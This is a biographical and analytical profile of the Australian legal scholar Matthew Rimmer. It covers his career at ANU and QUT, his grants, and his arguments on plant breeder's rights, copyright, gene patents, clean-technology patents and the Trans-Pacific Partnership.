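# Matthew Rimmer: his career, his books and his writing on robots and AI

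## Who is Matthew Rimmer, and what was his path from ANU to QUT?

Matthew Rimmer is an Australian legal scholar who works on intellectual property, the rights people hold over intangible things such as books, inventions and brand names. He has been Professor of Intellectual Property and Innovation Law at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane since 2015, and before that worked at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra from 2001. He is known mainly for four research monographs, on digital copyright (2007), biotechnology (2008), climate change (2011) and the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among Pacific Rim countries (2020). He has also written about the plain packaging of tobacco since at least 2008, and has edited or co-edited collections on access to medicines, Indigenous intellectual property, clean energy and 3D printing. His QUT staff profile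 lists three current research topics: the regulation of robotics and artificial intelligence, 3D printing, and public health.

### The rights he writes about

Copyright lets authors control copying and certain other uses of their original works, so a novelist can stop a stranger from printing the novel. In Australia the standard term is now the author's life plus 70 years. The Australian Library and Information Association (ALIA) traces the last 20 of those years to the country's free trade agreement with the United States, which is one reason a copyright scholar might read trade agreements.

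A patent covers an invention. A company that patents a new medicine can stop rivals from making or selling it, usually for twenty years, and in return must publish how the invention works. A trade mark is a sign that shows buyers whose goods they are getting, such as the name and logo on a cigarette packet. Plant breeder's rights resemble patents but apply to new plant varieties. The breeder of a new apple, for example, can stop a nursery from propagating and selling the trees without a licence.

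### Literature, law and the ANU years

Rimmer earned a BA with honours and a University Medal in literature from ANU in 1995, and an honours law degree there in 1997. He then completed a doctorate in law at the University of New South Wales (1998–2001), with a thesis on copyright titled *The Pirate Bazaar*.

In 2001 Rimmer returned to ANU, where he rose from lecturer to senior lecturer and then associate professor in the College of Law. He was an associate professor by December 2012, according to the disclosure statement attached to his *The Doha deadlock* (2012). While teaching there, he also worked at the Australian Centre for Intellectual Property in Agriculture (ACIPA), first as a research fellow and later as an associate director.

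ACIPA had bases at the University of Queensland, Griffith University and ANU. Brad Sherman, a law professor at Queensland, directed it. Two of the universities paid part of the cost. The rest came from the Australian Research Council (ARC), a government funder of university research, and from farm research bodies such as Horticulture Australia and the Grains Research and Development Corporation. Because farm bodies helped fund it, the centre had to be useful to growers as well as academics.

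*Maximising the Benefits of Intellectual Property for the Australian Horticultural Industry* (Sherman, 2007), the final report on a project that ran from 2005 to 2007, is a good record of the centre's practical work. Over two years the centre held 25 free seminars for growers, from Cairns to Bunbury, and more than 500 people came. It also ran two master classes for managers and wrote six fact sheets, a guide to commercialising research and a compendium of plant cases. The subject mattered to growers because many had to pay royalties on the trees they planted or the crop they harvested. By May 2006, plant breeder's rights covered 33 apple varieties, 49 potatoes and 259 roses in Australia. Rimmer's part in the project looks small. Sherman thanks him as one of seven contributing researchers, but lists other people as the key personnel and as the presenters of the master classes.

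The centre's main academic concern in those years was the spread of patents into farming. In 2007 it began a study, with horticulture funding, comparing plant patents with plant breeder's rights (University of Queensland, 2007). A year later the University of Queensland (2008) reported that Sherman's team had won an ARC grant to find out whether patenting plants, microorganisms and animals would help or hinder Australian agriculture. Rimmer was one of the grant's four chief investigators.

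### A worked example: the 2004 commentary

Rimmer's own contribution to the centre's practical work is *Plant Breeder's Rights* (2004), a manual on the Plant Breeder's Rights Act 1994 for breeders, scientists, managers and lawyers. The cover date is December 2004, but parts of the text must be older, since its outline lists a 2002 seminar series as upcoming. The manual is mostly descriptive and shows in some detail how one of these rights works.

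The right only lets its holder stop other people from producing, reproducing, selling, importing, exporting or stocking the variety's propagating material, such as seed or cuttings. In *Grain Pool of Western Australia v Commonwealth* (2000), Western Australia argued that the legislation gave breeders a positive authority to sell and export their varieties. The High Court rejected that reading and held that the right works as a patent does. It also upheld the legislation under the part of the Constitution that covers patents and copyright. Because of the decision, Rimmer expected no constitutional obstacle to laws on subjects at the outer edge of intellectual property, such as databases.

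To get the right, an applicant has to satisfy five conditions:

- The variety has a breeder. Discovering a plant can count as breeding, if selective propagation follows.
- It is distinct, meaning clearly distinguishable from every variety that is common knowledge, abroad as well as in Australia. Examiners prefer visible features of the plant and do not use DNA tests for this purpose.
- It is uniform. In a trial of 36 to 82 plants of a fully self-pollinating variety, for instance, no more than two may depart from the description.
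- It is stable, so that its relevant characteristics survive repeated propagation. For a variety grown from seed, the breeder normally has to show this over two generations.
- It is new to the market, or nearly so. Sales by the breeder may go back no more than one year in Australia and four years abroad, or six years abroad for trees and vines.

The condition about prior sales has defeated an application by at least one large grower. Sun World, an American fruit company, applied for rights in a grapevine that bears Sugraone grapes. The registrar refused because the breeder had sold vines in the United States in 1972, more than six years before the application. Sun World took the case to the full Federal Court and lost in 1998. The judges, applying the earlier Act of 1987, read "sale" broadly enough to include five other agreements, even ones that tightly restricted what the buyer could do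 with the vines. Rimmer advises breeders to be very sure of the date of first sale, since in some countries the time limit starts to run as soon as the contract is signed.

An application has two parts. In Part 1 the breeder describes the variety, supplies a photograph, makes an initial case that it is distinct and nominates a "qualified person", an accredited expert in that kind of plant. If the office accepts Part 1, the variety gets provisional protection for twelve months, which the office can extend. The expert then supervises a growing trial that compares the new variety with its closest relatives, and the results go into Part 2. The breeder also deposits propagating material in a genetic resource centre. The office examines the claim, sometimes in the field, and publishes a description and photograph in the *Plant Varieties Journal*. Anyone whose commercial interests the grant would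 affect then has six months to object. In 2004 an application cost about $2,000 in official fees, plus $300 a year to maintain the right.

Protection lasts 20 years, or 25 for trees and vines. The government's current guidance, IP Australia's *What are plant breeder's rights?*, has the same basic tests and nearly the same terms.

Rimmer's own opinions come through in his discussion of the exceptions. People may use a protected variety privately and non-commercially, experiment on it, or breed other varieties from it without infringing. A farmer who obtained the seed legitimately may save seed from the crop and sow it again, unless regulations exclude that kind of plant. The government can also require reasonable public access to a variety. Rimmer called the result "a much more balanced system than patent law". But a breeder could hold both kinds of right over the same plant, and the patent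 would then take away much of what the exceptions allow. Rimmer thought it "rather anomalous" that the plant system had a statutory exemption for research when Australian patent law at the time did not.

Rimmer was less convincing on copycat varieties. It may take 15 years to breed a plant and three months to add a gene to it in a laboratory, so the Act lets the first breeder ask for a declaration that a later variety is "essentially derived" from the original. If the office agrees, the first breeder's rights extend to the later variety. By 2004 nobody had applied for a declaration. Rimmer inferred that people obeyed the rules because they were so clear. But a first breeder had to meet eight conditions before the office would consider a request, including that the later variety already had its own protection. Ten years without an application could equally mean that the procedure was too awkward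 to use.

Holding a plant breeder's right also does not guarantee a win in court. Buchanan Turf Supplies held the right in a lawn grass named Sir Walter and sued a competitor that had passed off another grass as Sir Walter. In 2003 the Federal Court found too little evidence that the competitor had infringed the plant breeder's right, but Buchanan won under the general law against misleading conduct in trade.

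### The fellowship, the move to QUT and the grants

In 2011 Rimmer won a four-year ARC Future Fellowship to work on intellectual property and climate change. *Intellectual property and climate change*, the grant's entry in the national catalogue Research Data Australia, lists funding of $655,687, managed by ANU, from 31 May 2011 to 30 May 2015.

ANU gave him two awards while he held it: the Vice-Chancellor's Award for Public Policy and Outreach in November 2013, and an award from its communications and public affairs office in 2014. According to an Eco-Business profile from those years, he gave evidence to a parliamentary inquiry on tobacco packaging and took part in other inquiries on plant breeder's rights, gene patents and access to genetic resources.

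When the fellowship ended in 2015, he moved to QUT as a full professor. He led its Intellectual Property and Innovation Law research program until 2020. The program's public events included a half-day symposium on 3D printing at the State Library of Queensland, which QUT publicised in *3D printing shakes up intellectual property rights* (2018). Since then his affiliations have shifted towards health and behaviour. He is a chief investigator in QUT's health law centre and in its Centre for Behavioural Economics, Society and Technology, and he co-directs the legal project of a national research centre on ending tobacco use. He used to belong to the university's centres for digital media, the digital economy, justice and clean energy.

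The table lists his main grants. All come from the ARC except the last, which is from the National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC). His QUT profile and his own page on bepress, a site where academics post their papers, differ on several of the grant dates.

| Project | Grant number | QUT profile | Own page | Best-supported dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of botanical inventions | LP0348051 | 2003 | 2001 | 2003 |
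| Gene patents in Australia | DP0345648 | 2003–2005 | 2003–2005 | 2003–2005 |
| Unlocking IP (copyright and the public domain) | LP0562485 | 2006–2008 | 2005–2008 | 2005 or 2006 to 2008 |
| Promoting plant innovation | DP0987639 | 2009–2011 | 2009–2010 | 2009–2012 |
| Future Fellowship (climate change) | FT100100418 | 2011–2015 | 2011–2015 | 2011–2015 |
| Intellectual property and 3D printing | DP170100758 | 2017–2021 | 2017–2020 | 2017 to 2020 or 2021 |
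| Tobacco endgame centre | APP1198301 | 2020–2025 | 2021 onwards | 2021–2025 |

*Promoting Plant Innovation in Australia*, in the national catalogue Research Data Australia, gives the plant innovation grant's end date as 31 December 2012, a year later than the QUT profile and two years later than Rimmer's own page. An extension to a three-year grant would explain the difference. ARC grant numbers include the year of the funding round, so the "03" in the botanical project's number rules out a 2001 start. The grant number does not settle when Unlocking IP started, because a project can start the year after its round, as the Future Fellowship did. The tobacco centre's official title includes "2021–2025", and the grant list further down the QUT profile also has it starting in 2021.

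The fellowship was by far the largest of the three awards whose value the catalogue lists, and the only one he did not share. The plant innovation grant was $306,000, shared among four chief investigators. The gene patents grant was $265,000, also shared among four, according to Research Data Australia's *Gene Patents in Australia*. Sherman was on both teams, so for most of the 2000s Rimmer did his funded work on plants and genes with his ACIPA colleagues.

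Rimmer still holds the QUT chair, according to the university's profile. A QUT media item of 4 November 2025 about his support for Britain's bill to phase out smoking also called him a QUT professor, and there is no sign that he has moved since. The item appears on Infojustice, a site about intellectual property policy. His recent interests, according to Green Agenda's *Articles by Matthew Rimmer*, include greenwashing and the right to repair, the campaign to let people mend the products they own.

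## What did he argue about copyright and about patents on living things?

Rimmer's doctoral thesis, *The Pirate Bazaar: The Social Life of Copyright Law* (2001), is a cultural history of Australian copyright, told through quarrels among artists, including the plagiarism charges against the novelist Helen Demidenko, a dispute over a painter who added his own images to another man's landscape, and the fight over Napster, the first big music-sharing program. Rimmer interviewed people who had taken part. His main claim is that statutes explain only some of what happens in a copyright dispute, and that contracts, industry custom, ideas of fairness and newspaper coverage explain much of the rest.

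*Heretic* (2002), an article with the same title as one of the thesis chapters, is a good example of the method. The playwright David Williamson had written a play about the anthropologist Margaret Mead and her critic Derek Freeman. In the Sydney Theatre Company's 1996 production, the director Wayne Harrison had Mead turn into Marilyn Monroe and Jackie Kennedy. Williamson objected, and his agent hired a barrister with a view to seeking an injunction. His contract allowed only lines that he had written or approved. He also had a precedent in his favour. The Monty Python team, with a similar contract, had stopped an American network from broadcasting heavily cut versions of their programs. But Williamson backed down after other theatre people reacted badly to the threat of legal action, and the show took $1.1 million.

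Rimmer concluded that it was "outdated and unjust" to treat the playwright as a play's only author, when directors, performers and designers also shape it. Film law already recognised several authors. But his account leans towards the director. He corresponded with Harrison and thanks him as an informant, while Williamson's side comes largely from newspapers and a biography. Joint authorship could also let a director who fell out with the playwright block later productions, because co-owners of an Australian copyright generally need each other's consent to license it.

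### The iPod book

In *Digital Copyright and the Consumer Revolution: Hands off my iPod* (2007), Rimmer shifted his focus from artists to their audiences, and from Australia mostly to the United States. He argues that consumers were rebelling against two American laws passed in 1998.

The Sonny Bono Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998 added 20 years to copyright. For most new works, the term went from the author's life plus 50 years to life plus 70. For works that employees make for companies, it went from 75 years after publication to 95. Congress also gave the extra years to existing works, so American books and films from 1923, which were about to become free for anyone to copy, stayed in copyright until 2019. The extension for existing works is the hardest part to defend, because it could not encourage anyone to create works that had already been made. The Supreme Court still upheld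 it, by seven votes to two, in *Eldred v Ashcroft* (2003).

Australia lengthened its own copyright term in 2005, and Rimmer later discussed the consequences in *An Elegy for Greg Ham*. Marion Sinclair, who died in 1988, wrote the children's song "Kookaburra" in the 1930s. The longer term moved the end of the song's copyright from 2038 to 2058. In 2010 the Federal Court held that a flute riff in "Down Under", by the band Men at Work, copied part of the song. Rimmer called the case tragic and thought it showed that Parliament should reform the law.

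The other statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, bans people from breaking the digital locks that control access to copyright works, or supplying tools to break them. With a few exceptions, the ban applies even if the person does so for something copyright law allows, such as watching a DVD they own on an unapproved player. Kathy Bowrey and Rimmer had already examined the early fights over the Act in *Rip, Mix, Burn*. One concerned DeCSS, a program that unscrambled DVDs. In another, the recording industry threatened Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, over a research paper on music watermarks. In a third, the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, in 2001 over software that removed the locks on e-books.

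The book also covers a digital lock case in the Australian courts. Eddy Stevens sold chips that let Sony PlayStations run copied games. In 2005 the High Court found that he had not broken the law against circumvention devices, because Sony's system stopped people from playing copied discs but not from making them. The victory was brief, because the government widened the definition of a digital lock in 2006 to comply with the free trade agreement with the United States.

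Most of the other disputes turn on who should answer for copying done with a new device or service:

- **Home recording.** TiVo was a digital recorder that let viewers store television programs and skip the advertisements. Its legal footing was the *Sony Betamax* decision of 1984, in which the US Supreme Court held that taping a program to watch later was fair use, and that a company could sell a recorder with substantial lawful uses even if some buyers infringed.
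- **Peer-to-peer networks.** These let users copy songs directly from each other's computers. Rimmer had written about two of them before the book, in *Napster* (2001), and *Hail to the Thief* (2005), the latter on Kazaa, whose operators record companies had trouble even locating in a single country. In *Grokster* (2005) the US Supreme Court held unanimously that a company that promotes its software for infringement is liable for what users do with it.
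- **Sampling.** In 2004 the producer Danger Mouse mixed vocals by Jay-Z with music by the Beatles to make *The Grey Album*. EMI, which controlled the Beatles recordings, ordered him to stop, and many websites posted the album for a day in protest.
- **Google Book Search.** Google scanned whole library books and showed short extracts in search results. Authors and publishers sued in 2005.

Rimmer wanted Australia to adopt fair use, the open-ended American exception to copyright. In an ANU release of November 2006, *Google could be 'gagged' by new laws*, he warned that Australia's new copyright bill could hamper search engines, because commercial companies could not rely on several of its exceptions. He was half right, because Australia's listed exceptions would have given Google a much weaker defence for its book scanning, which an American appeal court ruled was fair use in 2015. But Google's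 ordinary search engine carried on in Australia without trouble.

### Copying a CD to an iPod

Anyone in Australia who bought a CD in 2005 and copied it to a computer and then to an iPod infringed copyright both times, usually in the songs as well as in the recording. Mondaq's *Copyright Amendment (Exceptions, Enforcement and Other Measures) Bill* explained that Australian law then had no general exception for personal use. The government promised that ordinary consumers would no longer count as pirates.

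The *Copyright Amendment Act 2006* added section 109A, which lets the owner of a CD copy its sound recordings if the CD is not a pirate copy and she makes the copies solely for her private and domestic use on a player she owns. The Act defines that use to include use away from home, so she may listen on the bus. Her computer qualifies as a player. Since the copy on it is lawful, she may copy that to her iPod. She may also lend the iPod to a relative.

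If she later sells the CD or plays the iPod copy in public, the law treats the exception as never having applied, and the copy becomes an infringement from the day she made it.

The parallel rules for other media are stricter. Someone who owns a film on videotape may make a digital copy, but the section does not cover copying a DVD. The owner of a book may copy it for private use, but only into a different form, and may keep only one copy in that form.

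In the November release Rimmer called the new exceptions "largely unworkable". That looks too harsh for CDs, at least in the version that Parliament passed the following month, but he had a point about films, since by 2006 people were buying far more DVDs than videotapes. The Australian Labor Party's senators, who had a related worry, wanted the exceptions to cover new technologies but thought this impossible in an Act built from specific exceptions.

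Rimmer set out his alternative in a 2012 submission to the Australian Law Reform Commission, *Copyright and the Digital Economy*, which draws on the book. He asked for a personal-use defence that would cover every kind of work and every technology and be as broad as the *Betamax* rule. The defence could be part of fair use or stand alone. He also wanted Parliament to stop companies from removing copyright exceptions by contract.

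A case from that year supported his argument. Optus, a telephone company, let customers record free-to-air football on its servers and watch it on their phones a few minutes later. Customers could legally have done the same with a recorder at home. But the Full Federal Court held that Optus had made the recordings, alone or together with the customer, and that the home-taping exception did not protect the company. Rimmer took the ruling as a sign that Australian judges would read the exceptions narrowly and that cloud services were at risk.

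Critics of fair use usually object that nobody knows exactly what it permits until a court decides. Rimmer replied in 2006 that American courts had already settled many common uses, including time-shifting, parody and thumbnail images, and that Australia's listed exceptions were themselves unclear. The Optus case supports him on the second point, since the trial judge and the appeal court read the same exception in opposite ways. The Commission recommended fair use in its final report, tabled in 2014, but the government did not legislate for it. Section 109A remains in the *Copyright Act 1968*, but it does little for people who stream their music, because they own no copy to start from. They depend on the terms of their subscription, so Rimmer's point about contracts matters more now than it did in 2012.

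### Was there a revolution?

Reviews of the iPod book were warm. In *Book Notes*, a two-page notice in the *Osgoode Hall Law Journal*, Wong (2008) found the argument cogent and enjoyed the jokes in the headings. She noted that the rulings it discussed were mainly American but thought the issues relevant elsewhere, especially in Canada. Kelman (2009), in the British *New Law Journal*, credited Rimmer with reviving historic arguments that the country's intellectual property bar seemed to have forgotten. The publisher's description opens with praise from Michael Geist, but this praise is not quite independent because Rimmer had consulted Geist, a Canadian law professor.

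Neither Wong nor Kelman seems to have pressed Rimmer on whether consumers were in revolt, and the evidence is mixed. The side he favours lost both *Eldred* and *Grokster*, and many people who downloaded songs probably just wanted free music. But there was some organised protest, including *The Grey Album*. *Whose Conflict?* (2010), an article on copyright and cultural institutions, cites Rimmer's account of public demonstrations over *Grokster*. "Revolution" still seems too strong a word for a campaign by activists, librarians and academics alongside much casual copying.

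### From bacteria to stem cells

Rimmer's next book, *Intellectual Property and Biotechnology* (2008), has a broader target. In LabOnline's *Is our antiquated patent system hindering science?* (2008), he argued that most patent systems date from the industrial revolution and so deal badly with inventions from the life sciences. Genes may fit these systems poorly because, unlike steam engines, they reproduce, occur in nature and are usually hard to replace with a different design.

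The book begins with micro-organisms. Ananda Chakrabarty, a scientist at General Electric, engineered a bacterium to break down crude oil. In *Diamond v Chakrabarty* (1980), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that he could patent it. The court reasoned that the bacterium qualified because a human had made it, and that whether it was alive did not matter.

The chapter on plants takes its title from Franklin barley, the variety at issue in the *Grain Pool* litigation over plant breeder's rights. Rimmer also compares two Canadian decisions. In 2002 the Supreme Court of Canada voted five to four to refuse Harvard a patent on the oncomouse, a mouse engineered to develop cancer, because a higher life form was not an invention under the Canadian Patent Act. Two years later the same court ruled, again by five to four, for Monsanto against Percy Schmeiser, a farmer who had saved and planted canola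 seed containing the company's gene for herbicide resistance.

Rimmer sees a contradiction here. In practice, Monsanto got much the same control over a living thing that the court had denied Harvard. A defender of the court could reply that Monsanto had patented only the gene and the modified cells, not the whole plant, but nobody can grow a canola plant without growing its cells.

In the middle chapters, Rimmer asks what counts as an invention. In *Funk Brothers v Kalo* (1948), the US Supreme Court had refused a patent on a mixture of natural soil bacteria, reasoning that the qualities of bacteria belong to everyone. Rimmer then turns to the Human Genome Project and to scientists who need patented tools for their research. In the leading American case on that problem, *Madey v Duke University* (2002), an appeal court left researchers almost no defence. It held that a university could infringe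 a patent even through non-profit work, if the work furthered its business of teaching and research. Australia's Parliament went the other way in 2012 and added an exemption for experiments to its patent law. Rimmer had pointed out in his 2004 manual that the law lacked one.

The best-known dispute in the book is over patents on human genes. Myriad Genetics, a company in Utah, held patents on BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes in which certain mutations greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The patents covered the genes once isolated from the body, and Myriad used them to keep other American laboratories from selling tests for the mutations. In Europe, research institutes and governments fought the patents, and Rimmer presents this as part of a wider rebellion against the European Union's Biotechnology Directive of 1998, which allows patents on isolated genes. He also covers patents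 on "junk" DNA, which does not code for proteins. A Melbourne company tried to license these patents to laboratories in Australia and New Zealand.

The last topic is stem cells. The same directive rules out patents on industrial or commercial uses of human embryos. In November 2008, after the book came out, the European Patent Office refused an American application for human embryonic stem cells under that rule, because at the filing date the only way to obtain the cells was to destroy embryos.

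### What the courts did about gene patents

Two supreme courts later ruled on Myriad's patents. In *Association for Molecular Pathology v Myriad Genetics* (2013), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that a natural stretch of DNA is a product of nature, and that isolating it does not make it patentable. The court allowed patents on complementary DNA because it does not normally occur in nature. Scientists make this version in the laboratory, without the non-coding parts.

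In Australia, Yvonne D'Arcy, a breast cancer survivor, challenged Myriad's claims to isolated BRCA1 sequences with mutations. She lost twice in the Federal Court, but in October 2015 the High Court ruled for her, with all seven judges agreeing on the result. It went further than the American court, because the claims it rejected also covered complementary DNA. The judges saw the substance of those claims as genetic information, which Myriad had found rather than made.

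These rulings suit Rimmer's sympathies better than his theory, because both courts rejected gene patents using long-standing legal rules. The Australian test, whether something is a "manner of manufacture", goes back to an English statute of 1623, well before the industrial revolution. But the process was so slow that Myriad's Australian patent had expired two months before the High Court ruled, which does count in his favour.

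Reviewers of the biotechnology book more often praised it as a guide than disputed its arguments. Jeremy Phillips, on the IPKat blog, admired how clearly it explained a technical subject, and Stefan Miller recommended it in the *Journal of Commercial Biotechnology* to readers on either side of the debate, according to extracts on EconBiz, a library catalogue. David Rogers came closest to challenging it, writing in the *European Intellectual Property Review* that practitioners who disagreed with Rimmer's conclusions should be able to say why. A patent attorney might object that companies will not pay to develop tests and treatments that rivals can copy at once. Neither court's ruling disproves that argument, because both courts decided what counts as an invention and left the economics to legislators. ANU's record lists 58 citations of the book in Scopus, a database of academic literature.

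### The edited collections

Rimmer edited three collections on related subjects. The first was *Patent Law and Biological Inventions*, a 2006 special issue of the journal *Law in Context*. He and Alison McLennan edited *Intellectual Property and Emerging Technologies: The New Biology* (2012) and wrote its introduction, "Inventing Life". Other contributors wrote about the history of plant-based medicines and what American patent law still allowed in medicine and biotechnology.

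He was sole editor of the research handbook *Indigenous Intellectual Property* (2015), and wrote its introduction and, with Robert Dearn, a chapter on Australia's resale royalty. Under that scheme, which began in 2010, visual artists receive 5% of the price when a dealer or auction house resells their work for $1,000 or more. The royalty matters particularly to Indigenous painters, because some sold canvases cheaply that later fetched very large sums. But it does not apply to the first resale of a work whose owner already had it when the scheme began, so many of the most valuable early paintings could be resold once more without payment to the artist. Rimmer had written about Indigenous art more than a decade earlier, in a chapter of *The Pirate Bazaar* on Bangarra, an Indigenous dance company.

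## What did he argue about climate change, public health and trade?

Rimmer's third monograph, *Intellectual Property and Climate Change: Inventing Clean Technologies* (2011), is about who may use inventions such as solar cells, hybrid engines and smart electricity grids. A patent gives a company a reason to invest in a better battery, because rivals cannot copy the battery. But the company can charge a high price or refuse to license it, and emissions will fall only if many people use it. The United Nations' climate science panel described the same trade-off, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *UN Climate Change Report Assesses Options For Technology And IP Policy* (2014).

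At the 2011 climate conference in Durban, governments disagreed about patents on clean technology. The United States defended strong patents, while India asked for a balance between inventors' rewards and the common good. Bolivia wanted poorer countries to treat clean technologies as public goods, free of intellectual property. *Patent Law and Compulsory Licensing*, Rimmer's 2012 submission to Australia's Productivity Commission, summarised his own answer as a "climate commons" that would respect patents but allow flexible use of clean technology. This is close to India's position and rather vague, so his specific remedies are more interesting.

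### Five ways to spread an invention

A compulsory licence is government permission for a firm to use a patented invention without the owner's consent. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on minimum intellectual property standards, normally requires the firm to try to negotiate with the owner first. The firm must also pay the owner adequately and sell mainly in its home market. A government can waive the negotiation requirement in a national emergency.

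Rimmer thought Australia's compulsory licensing scheme for patents was defective. Firms had seldom used it, which he blamed on unclear wording and complicated procedures. He wanted it to cover climate change, natural disasters, patents that delay major infrastructure, and exports of humanitarian inventions to poorer countries. In 2020 Parliament replaced the main legal test with a broader one based on the public interest, which partly does what he wanted. A licence still only permits a factory to make the product, without obliging the patent owner to share unpublished know-how about making it.

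Rimmer proposed a global patent pool for clean technology. A product can depend on patents held by many owners, any of whom could block a manufacturer. In a pool, the owners combine their patents, the manufacturer takes one licence, and the owners share the fees. But an owner with an especially valuable patent may earn more by staying out.

The Eco-Patent Commons, which several multinationals started in January 2008, went further and charged nothing. Companies eventually pledged 248 patents on 94 green inventions. Rimmer wrote a chapter on the scheme and also suggested open licences modelled on Creative Commons, the standard permissions that many authors attach to their work. The scheme closed in 2016, and *Green Technology Diffusion*, a post-mortem, found that it had not increased the spread of the pledged inventions. This weakens the case that patents are the main obstacle, though the companies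 may have given away patents that nobody wanted.

The other two remedies add to the patent system rather than loosening it. Climate Innovation Centres bring public bodies and companies together to develop clean technology and put it to use. Governments agreed on a network of these centres at the 2009 and 2010 climate talks. Rimmer also admired the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in the United States, which develops technologies that private companies then sell.

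Prizes pay for a specified result. The American L-Prize worked well. Philips won $10 million in 2011 for an LED replacement for the 60-watt bulb. Rimmer also cited Scotland's £10 million Saltire Prize for marine energy, but no developer generated enough electricity to win it.

Abbe Brown, reviewing the book in the journal *Climate Law*, thought people working in the field would find it "of immense value", according to Edward Elgar's page for the book. Rimmer later wrote a foreword, *Raising Climate Ambition* (2019), for Brown's book *Intellectual Property, Climate Change and Technology*.

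### Are patents really the obstacle?

The best evidence against the book's emphasis is in *Making intellectual property rights work for climate technology transfer and innovation*, by Jee, Hötte and colleagues (2024). They reviewed the literature and interviewed 20 intellectual property experts in Bangladesh, India, Kenya and South Africa. They found that patents had little effect, good or bad, on whether these countries obtained, adapted or invented climate technology. Many renewable energy technologies are mature, so their patents have often expired and buyers can choose among competing products. Much of what poorer countries need to cope with a hotter climate is also simple and seldom patented. These countries more often lack money, demand and people with the skills to run and adapt the equipment.

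Jee and colleagues found no clear case for or against suspending TRIPS for climate technology, and thought the debate over patents was distracting governments from more useful measures. The later journal version, by Ring, Burrell and colleagues (2026), also concludes that national capabilities matter more than patents. Twenty interviews is a small sample, and a German government agency commissioned the original study, but its explanation of why patents have little effect is plausible.

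The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, offers a reply in its policy brief *Intellectual property and the green technology divide* (2026). Rich countries hold 79% of green patents, China 19% and all other developing countries about 2%. The brief treats patents, cost and weak local capacity as parts of one problem. For example, a country may be legally free to issue a compulsory licence but lack the officials to manage one, or fear American trade pressure if it tries. The South Centre therefore recommends compulsory licences and patent pools together with finance and training, a list similar to Rimmer's.

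The ownership figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a patent has force only in the country that granted it. A Kenyan factory can freely use an American invention that is not patented in Kenya, as long as it does not export to a country where the invention is patented. Rimmer's case is probably strongest for newer technologies, such as synthetic fuels and clean manufacturing, which have fewer substitutes. Jee and colleagues accept that patents may be a problem for these technologies.

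### The Paris Agreement

Rimmer returned to the subject as editor of *Intellectual Property and Clean Energy* (2018), a collection on the Paris Agreement of 2015. Negotiators discussed several options on intellectual property, but the final agreement has no text on it. In *Article 10 of the Paris Agreement 2015* (2021), Rimmer noted that the agreement's article on technology promises developing countries support, including money.

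Countries rely on voluntary networks to spread technology, such as WIPO GREEN, run by the UN's intellectual property agency, and the International Solar Alliance. Rimmer (2019), in *Beyond the Paris Agreement*, found that these networks were short of funds and often duplicated each other's work. He wanted a proper intellectual property mechanism within the Paris system.

*Indigenous IP And Climate Change Subject Of New Book* (Saez, 2018) describes Rimmer's chapter about Tesla, which promised in 2014 not to sue anyone who used its patented technology in good faith. Rimmer found that the company kept filing patents and guarding its trade secrets. Another of his chapters in the collection is about Nelson Kanuk, a young Alaskan who sued the state over its inaction on climate change. The Alaska Supreme Court dismissed the case in 2014, partly because it thought emissions policy was a matter for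 the other branches of government.

### The Trans-Pacific Partnership

Twelve countries, including the United States, Japan, Canada and Australia, signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) in February 2016. President Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017, and the other eleven signed a revised agreement in 2018 that kept most of the text. In his book on the TPP, Rimmer contrasts Barack Obama's promise of a progressive trade deal with the text the negotiators wrote.

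He had set out several of his objections in October 2015, before the text was public, in an interview with Ciccocioppo (2015) for the University of Toronto's law faculty. One was that Canada would have to add 20 years to its copyright term, which was then the author's life plus 50 years. The agreement would in effect have exported the American extension he had criticised in his iPod book. Canada lengthened its term at the end of 2022, but under its trade agreement with the United States and Mexico.

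The hardest fight over medicines was about biologics, which are drugs made from living cells and include many cancer treatments. Regulators require expensive trials before they approve a new drug. For some years afterwards, a rival that wants to sell a copy cannot rely on the results, so it must wait or run its own trials. This protection can keep copies off the market even when there is no patent. American law protects biologics this way for twelve years and Australian law for five. The final text required eight years, or five combined with other measures.

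Rimmer's third objection was that the agreement lets foreign companies take a government to a private arbitration panel if they think its policies have harmed their investments. He cited claims against Canada under an earlier North American trade agreement. The drug company Eli Lilly had brought one because Canadian courts struck down two of its patents, and the gas company Lone Pine had brought another over Quebec's restrictions on fracking.

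Both companies later lost, in 2017 and 2022. Rimmer's chapter on the subject is titled "The Big Chill", after the fear that governments will drop a good policy rather than pay to defend it. A government's victory years later does little to remove that fear, though a defender of the system could fairly say that the panels did their job. Rimmer was wrong when he told Ciccocioppo that the agreement did not seem to exclude tobacco control from investor claims. The text published a month later let governments exclude it.

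The agreement's defenders argued that its members produced about 40% of the world's output, so lower tariffs among them would open large markets to exporters such as Australian beef farmers. Obama also argued that if the United States did not act, China would dominate the region's trade. Rimmer doubted the economic argument because stronger intellectual property rights raise the prices of goods such as medicines even as tariffs fall. In 2016 the US International Trade Commission expected the deal to raise American incomes by only 0.23% by 2032, which suggests he was right to be sceptical of the bigger promises. Obama's strategic argument is harder to answer with economic figures, and Rimmer mostly described it rather than rebutting it.

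More than half the provisions that the eleven remaining members suspended concern intellectual property, according to *The Future of Asian Trade Deals and IP*. The main ones are:

| Subject | What the suspended clause required |
|---|---|
| What can get a patent | Patents for certain new uses of known products, and for inventions derived from plants |
| Patent office delays | A longer patent if the office took unreasonably long to grant it |
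| Drug approval delays | A longer patent if marketing approval cut unreasonably into its term |
| Trial data for new medicines | At least five years in which rivals could not rely on it |
| Biologics | Eight years of protection, or five plus other measures |
| Copyright term | The author's life plus 70 years |
| Digital locks | Penalties for breaking them or supplying the tools |
| Copyright information | Penalties for stripping out details such as the owner's name |
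| Satellite and cable signals | Penalties for unauthorised decoding |
| Internet providers | Rules on their liability for customers' infringement |

The list covers much of what Rimmer had complained about. But most investor claims remained available, since the members suspended only those based on certain contracts and approvals. The abstract of *The Trans-Pacific Partnership* (2020) warns that the suspended clauses could come back if a later US president rejoined. The existing members would have to agree, but might well do so in return for access to the American market.

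### Medicines

In his work on drugs for poor countries, Rimmer considers how else to pay for research if high prices keep patients from getting the drugs it produces. With the philosopher Thomas Pogge and the law professor Kim Rubenstein, he edited *Incentives for Global Public Health* (2010), which covers patent pools, prizes, open-source drug discovery and charitable programs such as the Gates Foundation's.

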